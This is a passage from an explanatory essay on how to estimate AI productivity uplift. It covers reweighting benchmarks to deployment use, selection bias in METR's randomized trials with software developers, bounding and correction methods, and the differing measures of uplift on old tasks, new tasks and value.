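The same arithmetic works for benchmark scores, but it gives an expected score on the target's tasks rather than uplift. Poor overlap between the benchmarks and the target's tasks is a serious problem. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, to a US government database of occupations. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains but concentrated on computing and mathematics, which accounts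 for 7.6% of US employment.

The same team estimates that 70% of legal work is digital, but only about 60 of the 19,179 benchmark examples (0.3%) were legal. A law firm could weight those examples heavily, but its estimate would then rest on about 60 examples. The benchmarks covered 85.4% of general skills, such as gathering information, but that helps a law firm only if a system that gathers information well in other fields also does so in law.

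Even when a benchmark covers a domain, its average often ignores how much people use AI there. BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tasks, gives every task the same weight. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that equal weighting makes AI look more reliable than users find it. In the model, every possible task is a point on a line. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and interpolates across the gaps between them, so its average error within a gap is proportional to the gap's length. A benchmark with one item per gap counts short and long gaps equally, but users' tasks fall anywhere on the line, so they land more often in the long gaps, where errors are larger.

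Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. For gaps of length X, the general result is

error users meet / error on the benchmark = E[X²] / E[X]² = 1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge it is 3/5, which gives 1.36, or 6.8/5. If the points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users meet twice the error that the benchmark shows. Adding points everywhere at the same rate shortens all the gaps but leaves this ratio unchanged.

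The direction of the bias, however, depends on the model's assumption that users spend most time in the regions with the worst coverage. Developers plausibly do the opposite and train hardest on popular uses such as coding. If ω_d is the share of use in domain d, e_d the error rate there and n the number of domains, the gap between the error users meet and the equally weighted error is Σ_d (ω_d − 1/n) e_d. This is positive only if error rates tend to be higher in the heavily used domains. Equal weights can therefore overstate or understate reliability, and finding out which requires usage data.

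Gans's practical correction doesn't depend on the model of gaps. It replaces the benchmark's weights with the shares of use in deployment:

S_dep(m) = Σ_d ω_d s_d(m)

where s_d(m) is the score of system m in domain d. The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A scores 90% on coding and 50% on legal questions, while system B scores 70% and 75%. With equal weights B wins by 72.5% to 70%. For a company with 80% coding questions, A wins by 82% to 71%.

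An average weighted by use also hides failures in rarely used domains. If a domain makes up 1% of use, a drop in its score from 90% to 40% lowers the average by half a percentage point, even if mistakes there are disastrous. Gans therefore recommends reporting tests of serious failures separately.

Some evaluators choose the weights by hand. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives weights of 0.40 and 0.30 to two mathematics tests, 0.20 to a science test and 0.10 to a test of truthfulness. It presents the result as illustrative and recalculates it with other weights. Recalculating is a sensible way to check whether a ranking depends on the weights, but it can't show that any of the weights describe a real deployment.

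Another obstacle is the cost of grading, since a heavily weighted domain may have few answers that experts have checked. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose an estimator that combines a few expert grades with cheap signals, such as another model's ratings, for every item:

estimate = Ȳ_L − β (S̄_L − S̄_T)

Here Ȳ_L is the average expert grade in the graded subset, S̄_L is the average cheap rating in that subset, and S̄_T is the average cheap rating of all items, with all three weighted to match deployment. The factor β reflects how closely the ratings track the grades. Suppose experts mark 66% of the subset correct, and the cheap ratings average 0.75 there but 0.70 overall. The subset was probably a little easier than the full set, and with β = 0.8 the estimate falls to 62%. If the cheap ratings are too high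 by the same amount on every item, the estimate doesn't change, because the error cancels in the subtraction.

Zhang and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments for scores weighted to match deployment. They did test a related estimator on eight benchmarks, which estimates accuracy at each level of a feature such as difficulty. Its mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than with expert grades alone. The proofs for reweighted scores assume that the deployment weights are known and bounded, and that items with the same recorded features are equally hard in the benchmark and in deployment. Better grading makes the reweighted score more precise, but the score is still wrong if those assumptions fail.

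### Allowing for differences nobody measured

Sensitivity analysis shows how wrong a reweighted estimate could be if the source and target also differ in something unrecorded. Suppose AI saves 15 percentage points more in projects with thorough automated tests, and these projects make up 80% of the study's work but 40% of the work at the workplace where the reweighted saving was 0%. If those shares are the same for new and mature code, the workplace's true saving differs from the estimate by 15 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −6 points, so AI actually adds 6% to working time. An analyst who knows neither the extra saving nor the difference in shares can still calculate the error for a range of plausible values. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) develops such methods for trials, including one that reweights for the recorded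 modifier but not for the unrecorded one.

Deciding what is plausible is difficult. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) uses the recorded features for comparison. The analyst removes one feature, recomputes the weights to see how much they change, and then asks how the result would change if an unrecorded feature mattered just as much. A researcher can then say, for example, that only an unrecorded feature twice as important as the kind of code would reverse the conclusion. Readers can debate that claim more easily than the value of an abstract parameter.

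Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the idea to language models. They bound the error of a doubly robust estimate:

|error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can calculate the last two terms, σ and ν, from the data. σ is the typical size of the errors in predicting the model's loss from recorded features, and ν² is the average squared weight. In the coding example ν² is 2.19, which is also 100 divided by the effective sample size of 46, so the cases that are hardest to reweight also allow the most hidden bias. The analyst has to assume the other three terms. C_Y is how much the omitted variables would improve the predictions, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how closely those two changes are correlated. If the product of these three terms is 0.1 and σ is 0.4, the bound is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1.48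 ≈ 0.06, where 1.48 is ν. If the estimated error rate is 20%, the true rate could then be as high as 26%.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on the MATH set of competition problems and on two sets of altered versions. One set changed only surface details such as the numbers, while the other, harder set changed the reasoning required. The doubly robust estimate, which used MATH results to predict performance on the altered problems, was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the harder one. When the team used several older language models to describe the problems, the descriptions showed almost perfect overlap between MATH and the harder set because they missed the change in reasoning. A good overlap score may therefore only mean that the recorded features leave out what matters.

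The bound assumes that the source and target overlap in the omitted variables too, which may not hold. Lin and colleagues expected that GPT-4.1 had seen the MATH problems in training but not the altered ones. If having seen a problem affects the score, and the model had seen every problem in the source and none in the target, the two don't overlap in that variable and the bound doesn't apply. There is also no safe default for the assumed terms. When the team used the bound to train models, results improved most when the product of these terms was about 0.8 on one dataset and about 0.06 on another.

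### Where target weights come from

Gans suggests estimating the weights from usage logs or other records of what people ask. But logs reflect how people use an existing system under its current rules. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, software that sends harder questions to a larger model. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are hard, and the router sends 450 of the hard ones and 50 of the easy ones to the larger model. Hard questions then make up 10% of the smaller model's log. If a company wanted to use the smaller model for everything and took its weights from that log, it would give hard questions a weight of 10% instead of 50%.

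Users sort tasks in a similar way. Gans points out that people who can tell where an AI is unreliable stop using it for those tasks. A score weighted by their use looks good partly because they have stopped asking the questions the AI gets wrong, so Gans recommends reporting the share of tasks that people give to the AI alongside the value they get from it. For a company deciding whether to give everyone access, a record of all its work, such as a list of completed tickets, is a better source of weights than a log of AI use. That record still covers only past work, and AI may change which tasks people take on.

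The unit of measurement also changes the weights. A log that counts queries gives a one-minute question the same weight as a request that replaces a day's work. Wang and colleagues compare benchmarks with both the number of people employed in each domain and their total pay, and management gets more weight by pay than by headcount. Hours are a suitable unit for estimating time saved, and pay is suitable for estimating economic value. There may be no relevant log for misuse or for an unreleased model.

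Because target weights are so uncertain, a study is most useful when it publishes separate results for each kind of task. In the coding example, the saving in percent is 50s − 10, where s is the share of the work that is new code. If a manager knows only that s is between 10% and 30%, the effect could be anything from a 5% loss to a 5% saving. But a manager who is sure that s is above 20% can conclude that AI saves time.

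## Volunteers and withheld tasks in AI productivity trials

Reweighting gives the right answer only if a study's cases of each kind resemble the target's cases of the same kind. In AI trials they often don't, because volunteers decide whether to take part and which tasks to submit, and those decisions can depend on how much they expect AI to help. This problem is called selection on gains, and it is the main reason METR distrusts the second of its two randomized trials with software developers.

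### The early-2025 trial

For METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real pieces of work, called issues, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

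The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer with AI, but by chance the AI group had slightly harder issues. To correct for this, the team fitted a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take without AI, used as a measure of difficulty. The estimate of β corresponds to the 19% increase in time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

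Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%. But the developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Their misjudgment of AI's effect matters for selection because people can only select on the gains they expect.

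Becker and colleagues found little sign that selection had distorted this first result. Developers failed to finish seven issues without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Self-reported times showed a 24% slowdown, close to the 25% from screen recordings of the same issues. During recruitment, no developer mentioned reluctance to work without AI, but after the trial one said they would probably not take part again for that reason.

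### The follow-up and the pay cut

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The 19% slowdown in the first trial includes the six developers who didn't come back, so it isn't directly comparable with the returning developers' result.

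METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some of them declined to join. Others joined but withheld some tasks. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, because they might be randomly assigned to work without AI.

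METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut contributed. A simple calculation shows how pay can change which tasks enter a trial. Suppose a developer would do a task anyway, using AI, and expects AI to cut the time by a share g. Submitting the task brings a wage of w for every hour spent on it, but also a 50% chance of having to work without AI. For each extra hour of work that the developer can expect from submitting, the trial pays

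w(2 − g)/g

At $50 an hour, the pay comes to $950 per extra hour for a task on which AI saves 10% of the time, but only $61 for one on which it saves 90%. A developer who wants at least $100 per extra hour would submit only tasks on which they expect AI to save up to two thirds of the time. At $150 an hour, the same developer would submit every task. The example is invented, but it suggests that two trials with the same developers and AI could give different results just because their pay rates differed.

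Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks. The share of tasks missing from the trial depends on how many each of them withheld. If all developers have the same number of tasks and 40% of them each withhold a tenth, the trial misses 4% of tasks. If they each withhold three quarters, it misses 30%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but it doesn't give a figure for tasks.

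### Which problems damage the comparison itself

Developers refuse to take part or withhold tasks before random assignment determines which of the remaining tasks get AI, so the comparison between those remaining tasks is still fair. The 4% estimate for the new recruits may be good for the tasks they were willing to submit, but it doesn't cover the developers who refused or the withheld tasks.

Developers can also abandon a task after it has been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, which distorts the comparison. Some of METR's participants were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose each group starts with four tasks that take one hour without AI and four that take three hours, and AI saves 25% on all of them. The averages should be 2 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it. If developers give up on two of the long tasks when they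 can't use AI, the average without AI drops to 1.67 hours, and the apparent saving is only 10%. A regression that adjusts for forecast difficulty, like Becker and colleagues', would correct this if developers had forecast which tasks would be long, but not if they gave up on tasks that turned out harder than they had expected.

Timing errors also distort the comparison when they affect one group more than the other. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, fixes another bug during the 30 minutes it runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. If the task would take an hour by hand, the saving is 17% when the developer logs all 50 minutes and 67% when they log only 20. A screen recording would show the full 50 minutes, but researchers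 would still have to decide how many to count. Differences in quality also distort the comparison. Some participants said the finished code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they had used AI.

Standard quality ratings can miss problems that arise before randomization. The Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, which *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) used for its randomized studies, has separate headings for missing outcomes and outcome measurement. For an ordinary randomized trial, it has no heading for tasks that people never submitted. A trial could get the best rating under every heading and still provide little evidence about the work that developers most want to give to AI.

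METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. Refusals and withheld tasks would make the estimates too low if AI helps more where developers expect it to. Developers in the first trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, which gives some reason to doubt that they can predict where it helps more. But people can overestimate the gain on every task and still know which tasks gain most.

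An independent reanalysis of data METR released looked at this question and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's view only weakly, since the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference, and did not report confidence intervals. The cutoff also depends on the length of the task as well as how much AI is expected to help, so a forecast saving of 10% on a ten-hour task meets it, while one of 90% on a one-hour task does not.

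In the reanalysis, the analyst also guessed what the result would have been without selection. The analyst assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing and that they resembled the cases with the largest gains, including a developer with an estimated saving of 25%. This gave an overall saving of about 20%. The analyst deliberately favored high values and notes that the calculation can't correct for selection, because it includes no data on the missing cases.

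### Why reweighting cannot repair selection on gains

Suppose a company has 100 bug fixes that look the same in every recorded respect, such as length, kind of code and the developer's experience. AI would save 60% of the time on half of them and none on the rest, so the true average saving is 30%. The developers can tell which are which, and they submit to the trial all 50 tasks where AI saves no time but only 10 of the others. The measured average saving is then (10 × 60%) / 60 = 10%.

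Reweighting doesn't correct this underestimate, because all 60 submitted tasks have the same recorded features and so get the same weight. If the company also had other kinds of work, reweighting could correct the balance between them, but the estimated saving within each kind would still be too low. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (2014), Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl gave a graphical test for when researchers can correct for such selection. The analyst adds a node E to the causal graph for whether a case enters the data, and draws arrows into E from everything that influences entry. In selection diagrams, the arrows instead lead out of the S nodes. Researchers can recover the distribution of an outcome Y given X from the selected data alone only if X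 blocks every path between Y and E.

In the example, the path E ← suitability for AI → Y stays open. Suitability affects both whether a developer submits a task and how long the task takes with AI. Knowing whether the developer had AI doesn't block this path, so the trial's data can't determine the average for all tasks.

The analyst can block the path by recording the right variable. Let C be the saving that the developer forecasts for a task. If submission depends on suitability only through this forecast, then

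P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|do(x), c, E = 1) P(c)

The trial supplies the first term, the times for submitted tasks with each forecast. The second term, P(c), has to be estimated from all tasks, including the withheld ones. METR already collected forecasts for submitted tasks in its first trial, so it mainly lacks forecasts for the withheld tasks. The trial would also need overlap, meaning that developers submit at least a few tasks at every forecast.

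### Bounding the missing tasks

Without such forecasts, a researcher can still work out how much the missing tasks could matter. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach around 1990. The overall saving is an average over submitted and withheld tasks:

overall saving = P(submitted) × saving on submitted tasks + P(withheld) × saving on withheld tasks

Only the saving on withheld tasks is unknown, so the researcher replaces it with its lowest and highest possible values. Suppose that developers withhold 30% of their tasks, measured by how long the tasks would take without AI, and that AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks, as estimated for METR's new recruits. If AI would save between 0 and 90% on the withheld tasks, the overall saving is between 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8% and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 90 = 29.8%. The 30% is an assumption, not METR's estimate.

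The range is 27 points wide because the withheld 30% of the work could vary by 90 points. Finding out how much work developers withhold could narrow it. If they withheld 10%, the range would be 3.6% to 12.6%. METR could measure this share by asking developers to list all their tasks, including those they don't want to submit.

The lower limit of 2.8% assumes that AI never slows developers down on tasks they withhold. This assumption may be wrong if developers misjudge AI as badly as they did in the first trial. If AI added 19% to the time for withheld tasks, the overall effect would be a loss of 2.9%. But if withheld tasks gain at least as much as submitted ones, the lower limit rises to 4%. METR's description of its result as a lower bound also relies on this second assumption.

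These limits also treat the 4% saving as exact. Its confidence interval runs from a 9% loss to a 15% saving, which widens the range to between a 6.3% loss and a 37.5% saving. Neither range covers developers who refused to join. If they do a fifth of all the work and would also save between 0 and 90%, the original range of 2.8–29.8% becomes 2.2–41.8%.

### Corrections that use pay

James Heckman's correction, published in 1979, gives a single number instead of a range but needs stronger assumptions. Heckman's standard example was wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to withheld tasks, the method first estimates how likely developers are to submit each task. It then adds a term to the outcome regression to account for the difference between submitted tasks and all tasks:

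average among submitted tasks = average among all tasks + ρσλ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the savings, ρ is the correlation between a task's saving and its unexplained tendency to enter the trial, and λ depends on the share of tasks submitted. If the unexplained factors follow a bell curve and developers submit 70% of tasks, λ is about 0.50. With σ at 30 percentage points and ρ at −0.5, the average saving on submitted tasks is about 7.5 points lower than the average for all tasks, so a measured 4% would mean a true average of 11.5%. With ρ at −0.9, it would mean 17.4%. Researchers in practice have to model times with and without AI separately, as with doubly robust estimates.

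Estimating ρ reliably requires something that changes which tasks developers submit without changing how much AI helps. Otherwise the estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Pay could serve this purpose if a trial set it at random. METR's own pay cut can't, because AI improved and the participants changed between the two trials.

Suppose developers offered $50 an hour submit 70% of their work to a trial and AI saves them 4% of the time on it, while those offered $150 submit 95% and AI saves them 12%. If higher pay only adds tasks and doesn't change how people work, AI must save an average of (0.95 × 12 − 0.70 × 4)/0.25 = 34.4% on the added tasks. This calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. The higher-paid group still withholds 5% of its work, and if AI would save between 0 and 90% on that work, the overall saving is between 11.4% and 15.9%.

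Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg extended the idea in *Selective Trials* (2012) with designs in which participants reveal how much they value a treatment, and those who value it more are more likely to get it. Assignment is still partly random, so researchers can estimate the effect separately for people who value the treatment differently.

In an AI trial, a developer could name the smallest payment for which they would do a task by hand. A computer then draws a random offer between $0 and $400. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the developer works without AI and receives the offer. Otherwise they use AI and receive nothing. Developers do best by naming their true price, since a higher one could lose them an offer they would have wanted and a lower one could commit them to an offer they would have refused. A developer who names $100 works without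 AI 75% of the time, and one who names $300 does so 25% of the time. The researcher compares times with and without AI at each price, then averages over all prices. Anyone who names more than $400 always keeps the AI, so the researcher can only put bounds on the effect for those tasks.

This design works whether or not people value AI for the time it saves. In Becker and colleagues' trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor afterwards despite the measured slowdown, and some said that working with AI took less effort. A trial with this design will show whether the developers who ask for the most money save more time than the others.

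The payments might have to be large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, or about $3,500 for someone who earns $12,000 a month. METR calls this evidence weak, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month, and asking employers what payment they would accept.

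### When volunteers are too keen

Selection can also make AI look better than it is. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott examined 111 randomized trials, involving 8.6 million households, of a program that sent out reports on home energy use. Results from the first ten sites substantially overestimated the savings at the next 101, even after adjusting for detailed household data. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the program early, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also tended to start with the households that used the most energy.

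The first companies to test an AI tool may likewise be the ones with the most to gain. If so, the average result of early trials would be too high for companies that adopt later, even if every trial were flawless and however many there were.

Individual volunteers can also be keener on AI than the average developer. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) recruited developers through Facebook groups and the researchers' own networks, and acknowledges that people who had given up on AI tools were underrepresented or absent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) deliberately favored people with a positive view of AI in its survey. That makes sense for studying how developers work with AI, but it would be a poor basis for estimating the average benefit.

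The direction of the bias therefore depends largely on what participants have to do. METR's trial required developers to give up AI for half their tasks, which put off AI enthusiasts. A study in which people show how they use AI is likely to attract enthusiasts.

Recruiting only people who don't yet use the tool avoids asking anyone to give it up, but it excludes enthusiasts who have already adopted it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, which gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months' access to its coding agent, Claude Code. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin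 with.

The 14% figure is a fairer estimate of the effect of access, but it applies to people who had not taken up coding agents by March 2026, perhaps because they expected little from them. The control group also used AI. For example, 35% of the control group used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who received Claude Code. The trial therefore measured the effect of a modest increase in AI use, and the effect of using AI compared with using none could be larger.

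### METR's options for a new design

METR listed six ways to continue its research. The most promising is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, because it could bring in the missing developers and tasks while still studying real work. Randomizing the pay and recording every task developers withheld would make it better still.

METR could also assign fixed tasks so that developers can't withhold any. But developers could still refuse to join, and the results would be harder to generalize to their own work because the tasks would no longer be a sample of it. Becker and colleagues had criticized earlier trials for using artificial tasks.

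Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none gives developers less reason to withhold particular tasks. METR expects this design to deter even more developers from taking part, since some would lose AI entirely. It also makes the estimate less precise, because differences between developers no longer cancel out. With 57 developers and 800 tasks, each developer does about 14. If differences between developers accounted for a fifth of the variation in adjusted times, the 800 tasks would give only about as much precision as 800/(1 + 13 × 0.2) = 222 independent tasks.

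Observational data can be collected without taking AI away from anyone. METR (2026) tried to estimate how much time coding agents saved its own staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts. For each day, it divided an estimate of how long the tasks would have taken without AI by the time staff spent on them with AI. METR describes the result as an upper bound on productivity gains. Selection runs in the opposite direction from the trial's, because the transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give to an agent.

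Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times captures more of their work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms this way and found that coding agents increased lines of code by 30%. The number of completed issues and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing often depends on legal approval and other procedures unrelated to growth. If so, the comparison is sound for these firms, but they all use the same software to monitor their engineers and may not be typical.

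Surveys are cheaper than trials, but their respondents select themselves and can misjudge their own gains. In METR's survey, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

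METR's last option is to keep testing what AI agents can do alone. That avoids the recruitment problem but doesn't measure uplift.

No later METR trial has resolved the question. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling, and in December 2026 the only developer trial featured on METR's front page was still the one from early 2025. METR has moved on to studying a whole company, Anthropic, in an 11-week assessment summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The assessment drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration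 to AI assistance.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't depend on volunteers or submitted tasks, but it has no randomized comparison either. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Anthropic also builds the AI it uses and has strong reasons to adopt it early, so Allcott's warning about early sites applies to carrying the estimate over to other companies.

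## How AI changes the mix of work

The corrections so far assume that the target's mix of tasks stays fixed. In the coding example, new code remained 20% of the workplace's work. But developers who notice that AI saves time only on new code will probably take on more of it, and some will build things that weren't worth the time before. The mix of tasks then depends partly on AI access, so no single list of tasks can serve as the target. In May 2026, METR responded to this problem by defining three kinds of uplift, which can differ widely for the same person using the same AI.

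### Three measures of uplift

METR's "old tasks" are the ones a person would do on a typical day without AI. Its "new tasks" are the ones the same person would do on a typical day with AI available, including any they do without using it. Uplift on either set of tasks is the time the set takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift in value compares the worth of everything the person produces with and without AI, when they can choose their tasks in each case.

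In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer spends four hours a day on each type of work, both before and after getting AI.

| Tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Uplift |
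|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| New: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

Uplift in value depends on what the extra pull requests are worth. METR assumes that value is √(documents × pull requests), so each additional pull request adds less value if the number of documents stays the same. If pull requests rise from 4 to 8 while documents stay at 4, value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

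The three figures differ more when AI speeds up one task much more than another. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each. Uplift is 67% on old tasks (8/4.8 hours), 200% on new tasks (24/8 hours) and 124% in value (√16/√3.2). Someone could accurately say that AI made the engineer three times as fast or less than twice as fast, depending on which tasks they counted.

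### Why value lies between the other two

In both examples, uplift in value falls between the other two measures. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that this always happens under certain assumptions. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the time each task takes without and with AI, and x⁰ and x¹ the amount of it the person does in each case. Then

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰ ≤ uplift in value ≤ Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹ = uplift on new tasks

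where a ratio of 1.33 means an uplift of 33%.

The result comes from the theory of inflation, but uses hours in place of prices. To measure how much prices have risen, statisticians can price the basket of goods that people bought in the first period or the basket they bought in the second. The first basket gives the Laspeyres index and the second gives the Paasche index, as described in an IMF manual on price indices. In 1924 the economist Alexander Konüs showed under what conditions the true change in the cost of living must lie between the two.

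In METR's first example, the engineer could do the old tasks in six hours with AI, so eight hours on the same mix would yield 8/6 = 1.33 times as much of everything. The engineer is free to do that, so whatever they choose must be worth at least 1.33 times the old output. The same reasoning gives the upper limit. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of each in an eight-hour day. They chose the old tasks instead, so the old output must have been worth at least two thirds of the new output, and value can't have risen by more than a factor of 1.5.

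This argument assumes that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much, that people divide their time to maximize value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs about the speedup, like those of the developers in its first trial, could reverse the ordering.

Suppose AI increases the time a pull request takes from 60 to 72 minutes, but the engineer thinks it saves time and so spends six hours a day on pull requests instead of four. The engineer now produces two documents and five pull requests a day. Uplift is −9% on the old mix of tasks and −12.5% on the new mix, but the value of the engineer's work falls by 21%, more than either uplift figure.

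METR thinks the tasks in its two developer trials probably fell between the old and new mixes of work, because developers chose them without knowing whether they would have AI. In the first trial, AI didn't seem to change which tasks people worked on, so its effects on speed and value were probably close. The two effects are less likely to be close as people get used to AI.

### Tasks nobody would have done before

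The gap between value and uplift on new tasks is largest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would have taken months before, and its maker had built almost none, which suggests they weren't worth much. Suppose an app is worth three hours of its maker's time and takes 100 hours to build without AI and one hour with it. The calculation for new tasks counts 99 hours saved, but the maker is only two hours better off.

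*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. That person seems to do almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. The gain in value depends on how readily the reviews can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. At ε = 0, people need all tasks in fixed proportions, so the slow ones limit the gain. At ε = 1, they still spend the same share of their time on each task. At higher values, they shift time toward the tasks AI speeds up.

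If a share s of the person's time went to the task before AI, and AI makes it g times as fast, output grows by a factor of

((1 − s) + s·g^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

or g^s when ε = 1. If the literature reviews always took five minutes a day, ε is 1 and the gain is 96^(5/480) = 1.05, or 5%, although uplift on new tasks is 99%.

Cunningham calculates the gain when AI makes people five times as fast at a task that takes up 10% of their working time. The gain depends heavily on whether that 10% was measured before or after they got AI.

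| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the task took 10% of time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

A company that knows the share both before and after can calculate ε, and from it the gain, but most companies with usage logs know only the share after. Cunningham warns that even a company with both shares shouldn't assume ε stays constant when AI makes a task many times faster.

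### Speedups in usage logs

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, is the best-known attempt to estimate economy-wide gains from usage logs. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%.

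Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. They weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. They estimated that US labor productivity would rise by 1.8% a year for ten years if the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025. METR summarizes the calculation as 0.11 × ln 5, which is the formula for ε = 1 and gives a total gain of roughly 17%. Here 0.11 is the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, and 5 is the speedup.

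Claude's time estimates are rough. On 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for developers' own estimates. Conversation transcripts also don't show how long people later spend checking and fixing Claude's work.

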